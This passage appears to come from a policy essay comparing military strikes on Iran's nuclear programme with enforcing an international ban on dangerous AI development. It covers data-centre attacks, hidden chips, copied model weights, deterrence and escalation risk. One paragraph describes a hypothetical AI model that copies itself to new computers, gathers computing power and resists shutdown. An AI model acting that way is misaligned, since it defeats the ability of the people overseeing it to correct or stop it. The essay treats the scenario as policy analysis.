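The best argument for the strikes starts with the uranium Iran would otherwise have enriched. In the four weeks before the attack, its stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew by about 32 kg, from 408.6 kg to 440.9 kg. At that rate it would have produced some 600 kg more by the end of November 2026, enough for about 14 more bombs. As far as anyone knows, it has produced none. The bombing also hit the factories that turned uranium into metal and killed people who knew how to do it. Experts quoted by ynet in August 2026 thought Iran could build a bomb in under a year, which could be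 much longer than the estimated two to four weeks it would have needed before the attack.

Supporters can add that the inspections had not stopped Iran from accumulating the material. Inspectors reported each increase, but governments failed to agree on a response.

The opposing case is that the strikes destroyed the parts of the programme that outsiders could see but left the most important part, uranium that needs little further enrichment for use in a bomb. The first bomb's worth of this uranium adds more danger than later ones. Before the attack, near-daily inspections would probably have exposed a dash for a bomb, and the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. Now detecting a dash would depend on intelligence agencies finding a small hidden plant.

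The strikes have probably increased Iran's breakout time from weeks to months, and they have certainly increased the time to detect. By the inequality in the section on response times, whether an enforcer is better off depends on which grew more. An enforcer has more time to act than before if Israeli and American intelligence would notice a secret plant within a month, but no time if they would take a year to notice it.

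Israel's knowledge of where Iran's scientists slept suggests that its intelligence in 2025 was very good. The evidence on detecting buried construction is less encouraging. On 25 November 2026 Albright's institute described a fortified site at Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and a mountain near Natanz where Iran has also been tunnelling. According to The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026), the first signs of work dated from mid-December 2025. The institute could not tell what the site was for but did not rule out a nuclear purpose. Governments have better satellites and may have known about the site for months, but detecting a tunnel is much easier than finding out what is in it.

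On present evidence, the strikes destroyed Iran's working enrichment capacity, which is more than the leaked DIA estimate suggested. But they did not deny Iran the material for a bomb, and they made that material much harder to track. I would not call this a success under a ban that allows no violations, because the enforcers now rely on Iran's restraint or their own spies without being able to verify either.

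### Evidence that would decide

An inspection of the Isfahan tunnels would do the most to settle the debate over the strikes. If inspectors found their seals intact on slightly more than 200 kg of uranium, and could trace most of the rest to Natanz or to burst cylinders, the case for the strikes would become much stronger. Broken seals and missing containers would support the critics, even if Iran offered an innocent explanation.

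Inspectors would next need to visit the fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. An empty hall would mean that Iran lost all its enrichment capacity in June 2025, while installed centrifuges would mean that the bombers missed a plant. Swabs from the walls could show whether anyone had run uranium through the machines. Inspectors would also need the centrifuge workshops' production records since 2021, and a way to check them against purchases of the special steel and carbon fibre that the machines require. Without those records, an empty hall at Isfahan would not rule out another plant elsewhere.

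Iran could abandon Natanz and Fordow and still enrich its remaining 60% enriched uranium further in a building the size of a supermarket. The condition of the halls at those two sites therefore matters less than it seemed to in the early argument over whether bombing had "obliterated" them.

Outsiders could not tell from any of these findings what Iran's leaders intend. They would need internal documents or candid interviews, and they may wait years for either, as they did with Iraq.

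## Stopping a prohibited AI project

Bombing wrecked Iran's enrichment plants but left governments unsure about its uranium, which could be moved by truck. An enforcer acting against an AI project would have a worse version of this problem, because even if it destroyed the data centre, a finished model is a computer file that could be copied elsewhere. How hard the project is to stop depends mainly on how far it has got and where its chips are.

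| Target | What the enforcer must find | What partial success achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run in a known data centre | one big site | a delay |
| Training on hidden or scattered chips | perhaps hundreds of small sites | slower training |
| A finished model whose weights somebody has copied | every copy | very little |

Running a model takes so few chips that enforcement becomes far harder once training ends. Barnett lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each is. He considers weak enforcement reversible, but thinks creating a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo.

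### A training run in a known data centre

A large data centre is hard to hide. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* mentions an 840-megawatt campus that Google is building in Norway. At full load, the campus would use about as much electricity as 700,000 American homes. Even a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips needs roughly 10 to 15 megawatts, including cooling, which is at least a hundred times as much as the small enrichment plant described earlier. A violator could put the chips underground, but would still have to bring in the power and get rid of the heat.

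If the host state cooperates, its police can order the operator to switch the machines off without damaging anything. Chips that stop working without a licence would also allow this, if they existed in large numbers. Otherwise the enforcer has to consider sabotage or an attack.

Stopping the machines does not undo the work they have already done. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, so that a breakdown does not force them to start again. Suppose a run should take 100 days on 10,000 chips, and an enforcer destroys the data centre on day 60. If the violator has a recent checkpoint elsewhere and can get hold of 5,000 other chips, the remaining work takes 80 days and the run finishes 40 days late. Without a checkpoint, it must start again, which takes 200 days on the smaller cluster, and the run finishes 160 days late. If the violator has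 no other chips, it cannot resume or restart the run until it obtains some.

How long an attack delays the project therefore depends heavily on what the violator has left. Tracking spare chips and blocking the sale of new ones might add more delay than a second wave of bombing.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*, AWS confirmed that the attacks damaged the buildings and interrupted their power. Water from the fire suppression systems did further damage. American and Israeli forces reportedly struck data centres in Tehran during the same war.

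Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf without needing bunker-busting bombs or stealth aircraft. This supports Brookings' description of data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. But those sites were close to Iran and far from the United States. Most American and Chinese data centres are inside their owners' borders, which the Modern War Institute thinks protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Iran was also not trying to stop a training run, so the attacks provide little evidence about how long a run would take to recover.

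An attack on a shared data centre is likely to harm civilians, because it may hold the records of banks, shops and hospitals. Cloud companies limit the harm by keeping copies of important data in other buildings. A violator can protect its checkpoints the same way, so an attack could do more lasting harm to a small business without a backup than to the project it was meant to stop.

Iranian state media said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* claims that the attacks disabled some American military systems, but the damage AWS confirmed does not establish this.

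Iran's stated reason matters legally because, under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker may target an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most lawyers think the rule binds every state. A data centre that does military work can meet this test even if most of its customers are civilians. The attacker must still call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Lawyers disagree about how far to count indirect harm, such as a patient's death after a hospital loses its records, and about whether destroying data counts as damaging an object.

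An enforcer of an AI ban would have difficulty meeting the same test. A private company that trains a forbidden model may endanger everyone, but it is not yet contributing to military action. The enforcer would have to argue that the model is a weapon under development, much as Israel argued about Osirak. It would also need a legal basis under the UN Charter for using force at all.

### Hidden and scattered chips

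A violator that fears attack can avoid putting its chips in one conspicuous building. Barnett argues that large numbers of chips could escape notice, because smugglers leave few sales records for investigators to follow, and a government that expects a ban may stockpile chips beforehand and refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Large data centres now hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might deal with a few uncooperative states, but not if those states already had enough untracked chips.

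The chips can also be spread across many sites. In distributed training, small clusters work on one model and exchange updates over the internet. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves sites with up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. A violator could therefore divide 10,000 chips among 625 sites, none of which would look illegal on its own.

Spreading the project across 625 sites makes it more likely that outsiders will find part of it, but harder for them to recognise what they have found. If they had a 1% chance of discovering any given site in a year, they would discover about six on average, and almost certainly at least one. However, an inspector who found 16 permitted chips in an office would have no reason to raise the alarm without evidence linking them to chips at other sites.

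Barnett suggests several remedies. An agreement could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or allow fewer chips in them, internet providers could look for the traffic that distributed training produces, and intelligence agencies could search for the organisers. But a lower limit would subject many more innocent owners to inspection, and a competent violator may be able to disguise its traffic.

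Researchers may be easier to track than chips. Barnett points out that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might struggle to hide their absence. Regular interviews with researchers could help for the same reason. Tracking them would stop working if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Seizing only some of a project's scattered chips would still help a good deal, as seizing some centrifuges would. An enforcer that seized nine-tenths of the chips would make training take about ten times as long. A three-month project would then take two and a half years if its methods did not improve, and the enforcer would have that time to look for the remaining chips.

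Bombing is a poor way to deal with chips spread across hundreds of offices, and an enforcer that found them would usually do better to ask the local police to collect them. If the host state is hiding the chips in its own bunkers, the enforcer has the same problem as at Fordow, except that the power supply gives it more to look for. If two governments distrust each other's monitoring, Barnett's last resort is for both to turn their chips off and let the other side's inspectors check. This is a drastic way to settle a doubt, because both would also lose the use of their existing AI systems.

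### Copied weights

Barnett explains that ordinary training produces many copies of a model, because developers keep the weights on many chips at once as well as in saved checkpoints. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded every authorised copy, someone with access to the hardware might be able to extract the weights by measuring physical signals such as power use. This would be easiest for the developer. Barnett calls verifiably deleting weights "an unsolved problem".

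Suppose 100 copies exist and an enforcer has a 99% chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the others. The enforcer has only a 37% chance of deleting them all, and a single survivor can be copied again. Even if it did delete every copy, it would have no way of knowing that none remained.

The draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s from monitoring, so a copy of a prohibited model that survived a shutdown could still run on one. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 have about 1.3 terabytes. That is enough to hold the weights of the largest published models, which take up about one terabyte. Barnett therefore thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster.

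Controlling chips would still limit how much a copied model could do. A small cluster can run one copy of a very large model, while a big data centre can run thousands. This limit makes no difference if the danger comes from a single set of instructions for making a pathogen, but it matters a great deal if the model needs many copies to do harm. An enforcer could also act quickly when only a few people have the weights. Barnett thinks authorities might then stop the weights from spreading further, though it would be extremely difficult to prove that they had succeeded. At a minimum, he would have governments monitor how the developer uses its chips and keep watching for leaks, while accepting that a copy may have leaked before the monitoring began.

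He also considers a model that could copy itself to new computers, obtain more computing power and resist attempts to shut it down. Arresting the owner would not stop such a system. In 2025, Michael Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, assessed global countermeasures that included shutting down the internet and using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which disrupt electronics over very wide areas. Vermeer warned of severe collateral harm from such measures. Hospitals, water supplies and food deliveries depend on the same networks. Barnett adds that the measures might fail anyway, because some data centres have shielding against a pulse.

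The rule given earlier for acting on uncertain evidence has to change for measures like these. It assumed that acting against a guilty party works and does no harm of its own. If the action harms bystanders whether or not it works, acting is better than doing nothing only if

p × s × D > C,

where p is the chance that the danger is real, s the chance that the action stops it, D the harm it would prevent and C the harm it does. With p at 90% and s at 20%, D has to be more than five and a half times C. Human extinction would pass that test against almost anything, but a large cyber attack or an economic crisis would not justify shutting down the world's communications.

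### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think states will stop one another's dangerous AI projects without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued that the great powers were already approaching this situation. In their view, if one power made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would fear defeat and disable the project, and knowing this would deter every power from trying. They named the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

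A state can begin with espionage, move on to covert sabotage that spoils a training run, and finally attack the data centre with missiles or bombs. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments make their planned sequence of responses known in advance, build AI data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. These measures would reduce the danger to civilians and the chance of an attack based on a misunderstanding.

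MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. To deter a nuclear attack, a government needs forces that can survive the attack and retaliate, and it will know when it has been attacked. MAIM relies on the threat of physical denial, so a government using it has to discover the project and disable it within the breakout time.

The threat might also be carried out. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other even though both would gain from cooperating. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the American one first.

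| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States scores one point more by sabotaging, whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore sabotage and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each by cooperating. Root finds the same pattern in a game played once, where cooperation brings the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

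Repeating the game can change this. Suppose each side cooperates until the other sabotages it, and then sabotages forever. With these payoffs, each side does at least as well by cooperating if the chance of another round is at least one in three. Governments that expect to compete for decades might easily meet that condition. But a government that believes its rival's next model will settle the contest permanently expects no further rounds, so it has good reason to sabotage now.

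### Unclear thresholds and short delays

Critics of MAIM, such as Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, doubt that rivals would know when to act. A nuclear test is a distinct event, but AI models improve in many small steps, and a company using AI to speed up its own research may look from outside like any other busy data-centre customer. Barnett similarly argues that governments that want to restrain AI may recognise a capability threshold only after somebody has crossed it, because nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do.

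Supporters can reply that deterrence has often worked without an exact limit, because a government unsure how much its rival will tolerate may stop well short of provoking it. Spies may also learn things that satellite images don't show, since a leading AI project employs many people and depends on outside suppliers. Both replies have some merit, but uncertainty can also lead a state to attack too soon. If it suspects everything its rival does, it might bomb an ordinary commercial project.

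Critics also expect governments to hide or harden their data centres once somebody threatens to attack them. The recommended transparency is meant to prevent this, but it requires a government to leave one of its most valuable assets exposed to its enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar exposure in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other, and the treaty lasted 30 years. But both already had large arsenals, and neither expected the other's next weapon to end the competition.

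Sabotage may also gain only a short delay, and if an enforcer had to keep repeating it, the odds of success would fall, as they do with repeated strikes on reactors. Supporters answer that even a few months may be enough to get the other side to negotiate, or at least to deny it a decisive lead. That is plausible if a settlement is on offer, but otherwise sabotage may just persuade the target to move its next project somewhere safer, as Iraq did after the strike on Osirak.

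Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers who argued in 2025 against racing to build human-level AI, think carefully designed deterrence could perhaps help, but they put more hope in cooperation. MAIM would probably work best for discouraging an open, expensive bid for dominance while governments negotiate something better. It offers much less protection against a project that nobody notices, and none against a model that already exists in many copies.

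### Stokes's exercise

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers what the United States should do if China is about to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Its author, Jacob Stokes, served in the Obama administration and now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He does not predict whether or when AGI will arrive, but assumes that it is imminent or already exists and asks how the two countries might behave.

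A former Obama administration official wants the US government to run an exercise that tests when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Press coverage concentrated on military strikes. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar quotes him as saying that bombs and missiles, which he calls the final option, would "carry the most escalation risk". He also recommends diplomatic channels with China, so it would be unfair to read the exercise as a decision to launch strikes.

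An exercise would be a cheap way to find gaps in the planning. RAND has been running similar ones. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants faced an acute crisis involving advanced AI and a simulated National Security Advisor led the discussion. Officials who take part can find out what evidence they would demand before acting and how long it would take to get. Stokes said in September 2026 that agencies such as the Defense Department should start assessing what intelligence they would need. An exercise is weaker evidence about what leaders would do in a real crisis, because the players do not face the consequences of their decisions.

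The exercise should include the possibility that the data centre is the wrong target. CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive at a distinct, observable moment. If American intelligence recognised it only after training, the United States might destroy the data centre while the weights survived elsewhere.

Stokes's aim also differs from enforcing a ban. He recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. That might restore the balance between the two countries, but both would then have the technology instead of one. An enforcer that kept a copy of every forbidden model it found would struggle to persuade others that the prohibition applied to everyone.

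Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The Chinese state runs the newspaper, which had good reason to object, but the article also fairly warned that any country could label another's supercomputers or power grid a strategic threat. If China believed that American AI endangered it, it could use the same reasoning to consider attacking data centres in Virginia or Texas.

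### The draft treaty's protective actions

An agreement could at least define violations in advance. The draft by Scher and colleagues does this with compute thresholds and limits on chips and research, and it provides for increasing pressure on anyone who breaks the rules or stays outside the agreement. Members would first offer incentives, such as security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and could go on to impose sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, members could disrupt the AI project itself.

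The draft allows "protective action" as a last resort. A member with credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task), or is about to start, may take necessary and proportionate steps to stop it. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on the facilities. Unless time is too short, the member should first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

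A state that uses force must keep harm to civilians as low as it practicably can, and may not use the operation to seize territory or change a regime. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it must end the action once the threat is gone. Other members promise not to retaliate for a proper protective action or treat it as a provocation.

These clauses would have answered some of the complaints about past strikes. A public statement would give other governments claims to check, which they lacked when Israel stayed silent after bombing Al Kibar. The ban on wider aims would also have ruled out much of the 2026 war on Iran, which began with the killing of the country's leader. But a member could still act on its own reading of the evidence before anyone else had confirmed it. The promise not to retaliate would help most when the target accepted that it had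 been cheating, which violators rarely do.

The clauses have less legal force against states that have not joined. The draft invokes the right of self-defence and argues that the speed and scale of the danger may require acting early. States that joined would have accepted that reading in advance, but an attack on a state that had not would revive the old dispute over how imminent a threat must be before self-defence permits force.

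A ban among the leading countries would not hold for long unless they also dealt with countries outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. That would be enough time to apply sanctions and restrict chip sales before anyone had to consider bombing. Most of those competitors would also be much weaker than the coalition.

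Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. That is reasonable when they sign an agreement, but the Security Council's unity over disarming Iraq lasted only a few years. Leaders who successfully stop AI development may become less afraid of it, especially if they can see the benefits they gave up but not the disaster they prevented.

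The draft also depends on its two founders, the United States and China, which limits its use against either of them. They have the chips and the researchers that make a violation most dangerous. Protective action might stop a small country that had bought 10,000 chips, but if one of the founders committed the violation, the other would be considering an attack on the home territory of a nuclear power.

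## The risk that a strike starts a larger war

A strike that destroys the right building in response to a real violation can still do more harm than good if the target fights back and the war spreads. This risk depends partly on what the target thinks the attack is for. Enforcers mostly plan preventive strikes, against dangers that are still some way off. But a government that sees bombers approaching cannot tell how much the enforcer intends to destroy, and it may strike pre-emptively because waiting seems more dangerous.

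### Reciprocal fear

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained the problem with an example in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar just left. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, so either may fire first in what he considers self-defence. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

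He tested whether such fears reinforce each other when both sides are rational. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a war that both start at once 0. Neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, but each may attack anyway, through accident or madness, with a probability that both know. If that probability is 20% for each side, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Both switch to attacking once either side's probability passes 50%.

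Rational fear therefore does not build up gradually in this model, but fear does build up if people shoot from nervousness, because each person's fright then makes the other more frightened. Real crises probably involve both rational fear and nervousness.

The limit depends heavily on the advantage of surprise. If surprising the other side were worth 0.9 and being surprised −0.9, the limit would fall from 50% to 10%, so a much smaller suspicion would be enough to start a war. Schelling concluded that a government can gain by making itself visibly less able to surprise its opponent. This is a problem for an enforcer, which needs surprise to catch a violator before the equipment disappears.

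### When a strike is worth the risk

By a simple rule, a strike is worthwhile only if

p × q × r × D > w × W.

Here p is the chance that the violation is real, q is the chance that it would end in catastrophe if nobody intervened, and r is the share of that risk the strike removes. D is the loss from the catastrophe, w is the chance that the strike starts a larger war, and W is the loss from that war.

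The table starts from the 18% chance of guilt after one alarm in the earlier example (18.4% before rounding), with q assumed to be 20% throughout.

| Case | p | r | w | How many times as bad as the war the catastrophe must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 18.4% | 50% | 10% | 5.4 |
| Two independent alarms | 91% | 50% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Certain evidence | 100% | 50% | 10% | 1 |
| Certain evidence, poor strike | 100% | 10% | 10% | 5 |
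| Certain evidence, war as likely as not | 100% | 50% | 50% | 5 |

Better evidence that a prohibited project exists greatly strengthens the case for bombing it. But if a strike would miss most of the project's important parts, an enforcer may do better not to bomb it, even when it knows the project is real.

The rule leaves out the people the strike itself kills and the inspections it may end. Like the earlier rule for acting on an alarm, it compares striking only with doing nothing. It treats r as positive, but a strike that persuades a government to start a secret programme could make catastrophe more likely. It also covers only one strike. If each strike has a 10% chance of starting a war, four strikes have a 34% chance of starting at least one.

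After seeing a forbidden project bombed, some governments may give up their own, while others may decide that they need a better deterrent. A government deciding whether to strike might also accept a 10% risk of a war that would be fought mostly in another country, whose people would bear most of the loss.

### China in 1963–64

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes, from declassified documents, how American presidents considered and rejected an attack on China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the few Chinese facilities. His officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks, and in 1963 they discussed a commando raid with Taiwan's government.

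Kennedy wanted Soviet help, or at least consent, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused. He may have hoped to mend relations with Beijing, and he certainly feared how other Communists would react if the talks leaked. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, then studied what a Chinese bomb would change. He concluded that it would not pose a major threat to American interests or alter the balance of power in East Asia, and that attacking without the Soviets would do serious political damage. In the rule's terms, he thought q was low.

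George Rathjens of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected that the United States would be far more devastated than China by the loss of two or three of its largest cities. He also thought Robert Johnson had undervalued an attack as a warning to other countries that wanted a bomb. But President Lyndon Johnson was determined to avoid a war with China and faced an election in November 1964. China exploded its first bomb that October.

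The bomb China tested used highly enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium. A raid planned around plutonium might have missed the most important part of the programme. Burr and Richelson are certain that an attack would have done far more harm than good, since China did not become more aggressive after its test.

### China in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union itself threatened to attack China's nuclear sites. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Americans made it known that they would object. In September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport, and border talks began the next month.

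It is still unclear what stopped Moscow, or whether it ever meant to attack. American disapproval and the prospect of a long war against a country of some 800 million people probably both mattered. China had also tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, so the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying every weapon that might hit a Soviet city. The threat may have been a bluff to make China negotiate, which China then did.

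### North Korea in 1994

In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed fuel containing enough plutonium for about five bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. William Perry, the US Defense Secretary, had the Pentagon plan a strike on the site. He was confident that the strike would destroy the reactor, but thought it would probably lead to war. North Korea had thousands of guns near the border, many of them within range of Seoul. American commanders estimated that a war would cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months.

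South Korea's president opposed a strike, and the Clinton administration chose to seek sanctions first. On 16 June, while Clinton and his advisers were discussing reinforcements, former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang with the North Korean offer that led to the eight-year freeze.

North Korea deterred a strike on Yongbyon without a nuclear weapon, so the distinction between nuclear-armed states and all others is less sharp than it looks. It now has around 50 warheads, by published estimates, and missiles that may be able to reach the United States. The decision not to strike may still have been right, since North Korea has not launched a nuclear attack and a war might have killed hundreds of thousands of people. But the best argument for striking was that a strike would be far more dangerous later, as it now is.

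### When uncertainty leads to mistaken wars

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a choice like the one these governments faced. If everybody can see a state's decision to arm, its rivals' threat of preventive war deters it, and peace prevails. If a state can arm unseen, it may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

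A much simpler game illustrates the idea. Suppose a strike always works but leaves the enforcer worse off by 1, while facing an armed rival leaves it worse off by 10. The weapon is worth four times what the rival spends to build it, and the enforcer cannot see whether the rival is building one. If the rival never armed, the enforcer would have no reason to strike, and then the rival could safely arm. So neither can settle on a fixed policy. In equilibrium, the rival arms 10% of the time, so the enforcer expects to lose 1 whether it strikes or waits. The enforcer strikes 75% of the time, so the rival gains nothing on average by arming.

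Nine out of ten strikes then hit a state that was not arming. If the enforcer lost 5 from a strike instead of 1, the rival would arm half the time and only half the strikes would be mistaken. When strikes are effective and the enforcer loses little by them, they deter more violations but also lead to more mistakes, because the enforcer needs less suspicion to justify one. An enforcer with better bombers therefore still needs better evidence to avoid mistaken strikes.

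Real governments usually have some evidence and do not strike at random, so the proportions are not predictions. Another paper, *Peaceful Uncertainty*, argues that standard models of shifting power predict too many wars because they assume that states know how the balance will change. Real states have to estimate the change from what they and their rivals have now. Including this uncertainty in the model makes war less likely but still possible.

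### When inspection makes an attack easier

Inspections can reduce uncertainty, but inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is why governments so seldom let them in, even though an arms race costs both sides money. A visit to a military base may confirm that it contains no forbidden weapons, but it may also show how to attack the base.

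Any agreement must therefore let inspectors see enough to expose cheating without making the inspected state vulnerable to attack. Suppose inspectors need to see 70% of a country's sites to deter cheating, but an attack becomes tempting once they have seen 50%. No agreement can then satisfy both sides, even if both would much prefer one to an arms race. If the safe limit were 80%, an agreement could work by opening between 70% and 80% of sites. In the model, some agreement is always possible if inspections reveal nothing of military use, even when the temptation to cheat is very strong.

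This modifies Debs and Monteiro's conclusion. Uncertainty about arming can lead to war only if the inspecting side cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. If it could make that promise, the suspected state could resolve the uncertainty by letting inspectors in.

Coe and Vaynman find the problem in three settings. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because it feared that the United States would use the access to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count from outside the shipyards. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

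The argument is persuasive for Iraq after 1996, but less so for the years before, when Iraq had a biological programme to conceal. A government may obstruct inspectors for both reasons at once, and outsiders cannot easily tell which matters more.

The trade-off is worse when the forbidden work is small in scale and easy to disguise. Enrichment plants and reactors are few and large, so inspectors can check them without touring army bases. Work on the bomb itself easily passes for ordinary explosives testing, so checking a ban on it requires far more intrusive visits. Inspections are also less dangerous to a country where civilian firms own the relevant sites and newspapers already report most of what inspectors would see.

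An enforcer's power to strike can weaken verification. As its bombing becomes more precise, inspectors' notes become more useful to an attacker, and a nervous government will show inspectors less. An inspectorate could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a site complies and keeping the site's plans and coordinates secret. But this protects the inspected state only if nobody leaks or steals the details, and Iran already suspects that inspections help its attackers.

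### Iran's retaliation

Iraq and Syria did not retaliate for the raids on their reactors. Iran did so twice, on very different scales.

In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and some 1,000 drones at Israel, killing around 30 people. Iran counted more than 1,000 of its own dead. After the American bombing, it fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, a US air base in Qatar, but gave notice beforehand and killed nobody. The ceasefire came the next day.

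The war that began on 28 February 2026 had not ended by late November. Iran attacked commercial ships and tried to close the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil and oil products a day passed through the strait, some 20% of the world's oil trade, according to *W wojnie amerykańsko-irańskiej nie będzie zwycięzców* (2026), a review of the war by the Polish defence site Portal Obronny. Brent crude, the main international oil price, peaked at $119.50 a barrel in early March. In early November, about nine ships a day crossed with their tracking devices on, compared with 85 before the war.

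The fall in traffic is smaller than that suggests, because many captains have switched their trackers off. The US military says it has protected more than 4,000 commercial ships in the strait in recent months, according to *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a newsletter that collects press reports. The newsletter also cites an estimate that regional oil flows had nearly recovered by October, reaching 15 to 16 million barrels a day, before falling to about 13 million in early November.

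Attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz reached their highest level eight months into the war. HotNews.ro's *Atacurile iraniene din Strâmtoarea Ormuz, la cel mai ridicat nivel* cites British naval monitors who recorded more than 30 attacks in October, after an average of about 10 incidents a month. The monitors recorded at least 22 more incidents by 22 November. AVDD cites the same monitors but reports 17 attacks up to 25 November, possibly because they count attacks separately from other incidents. Iran blames mines for many of the explosions. Analysts quoted by HotNews.ro think Iran is losing its hold on the strait and attacking more ships to force concessions.

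The fighting also spread to countries that had not bombed Iran. Oil loading at the Saudi port of Yanbu stopped in September, and the pipeline that lets Saudi oil bypass Hormuz was out of action after attacks on the kingdom's energy facilities, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How the Iran war could affect oil prices*. In November, Saudi Arabia and the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, were bombing each other, and Pakistan said it was sending troops to help the Saudis. That month Iranian state media also claimed that "enemy navigation systems" on an Omani island had been destroyed, according to International Business Times' *Iran Reportedly Attacked Shipping Navigation Systems in Oman* (2026). The Red Sea route was also dangerous, so some ships had been sailing round Africa since the summer, which added $2.5 million to the cost of a voyage, according to International Business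 Times' *The World's Oil Tankers Are Seeking To Flee Hormuz* (2026).

Oil markets have adapted better than many people feared. Brent opened at $94.62 on 5 November, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 251*, and CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reported that prices fell slowly later in the month despite the attacks.

The Pentagon had spent $47.1 billion on the Iran war by 16 October, about $29 billion of it on ammunition. *The Iran war has cost U.S. households nearly $2,000 each* (John, 2026) takes its figure from the forecasting firm Moody's. Across some 130 million households, that is around $250 billion, or about five times what the Pentagon spent, although the two totals may overlap. Iran's government estimates the country's material damage at about $270 billion, which outsiders cannot easily verify. Portal Obronny reports thousands of Iranians killed and tens of thousands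 wounded.

The attackers killed Iran's supreme leader in the first strikes, so this war did not grow by accident out of a limited raid. But they had expected a few weeks of fighting. Of the four main attacks on nuclear programmes covered here, two brought no retaliation, one led to a twelve-day war and one led to a regional war that has lasted nine months. Four cases are too few to estimate w, but they give no reason to think that 10% is too high.

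A long limited war also carries a continuing risk of general war. Schelling argued that each enlargement of a limited war raises the chance of a general one, which may begin without anyone choosing it. If that risk were 1% a week, it would add up to about a third over nine months.

### Targets with nuclear weapons

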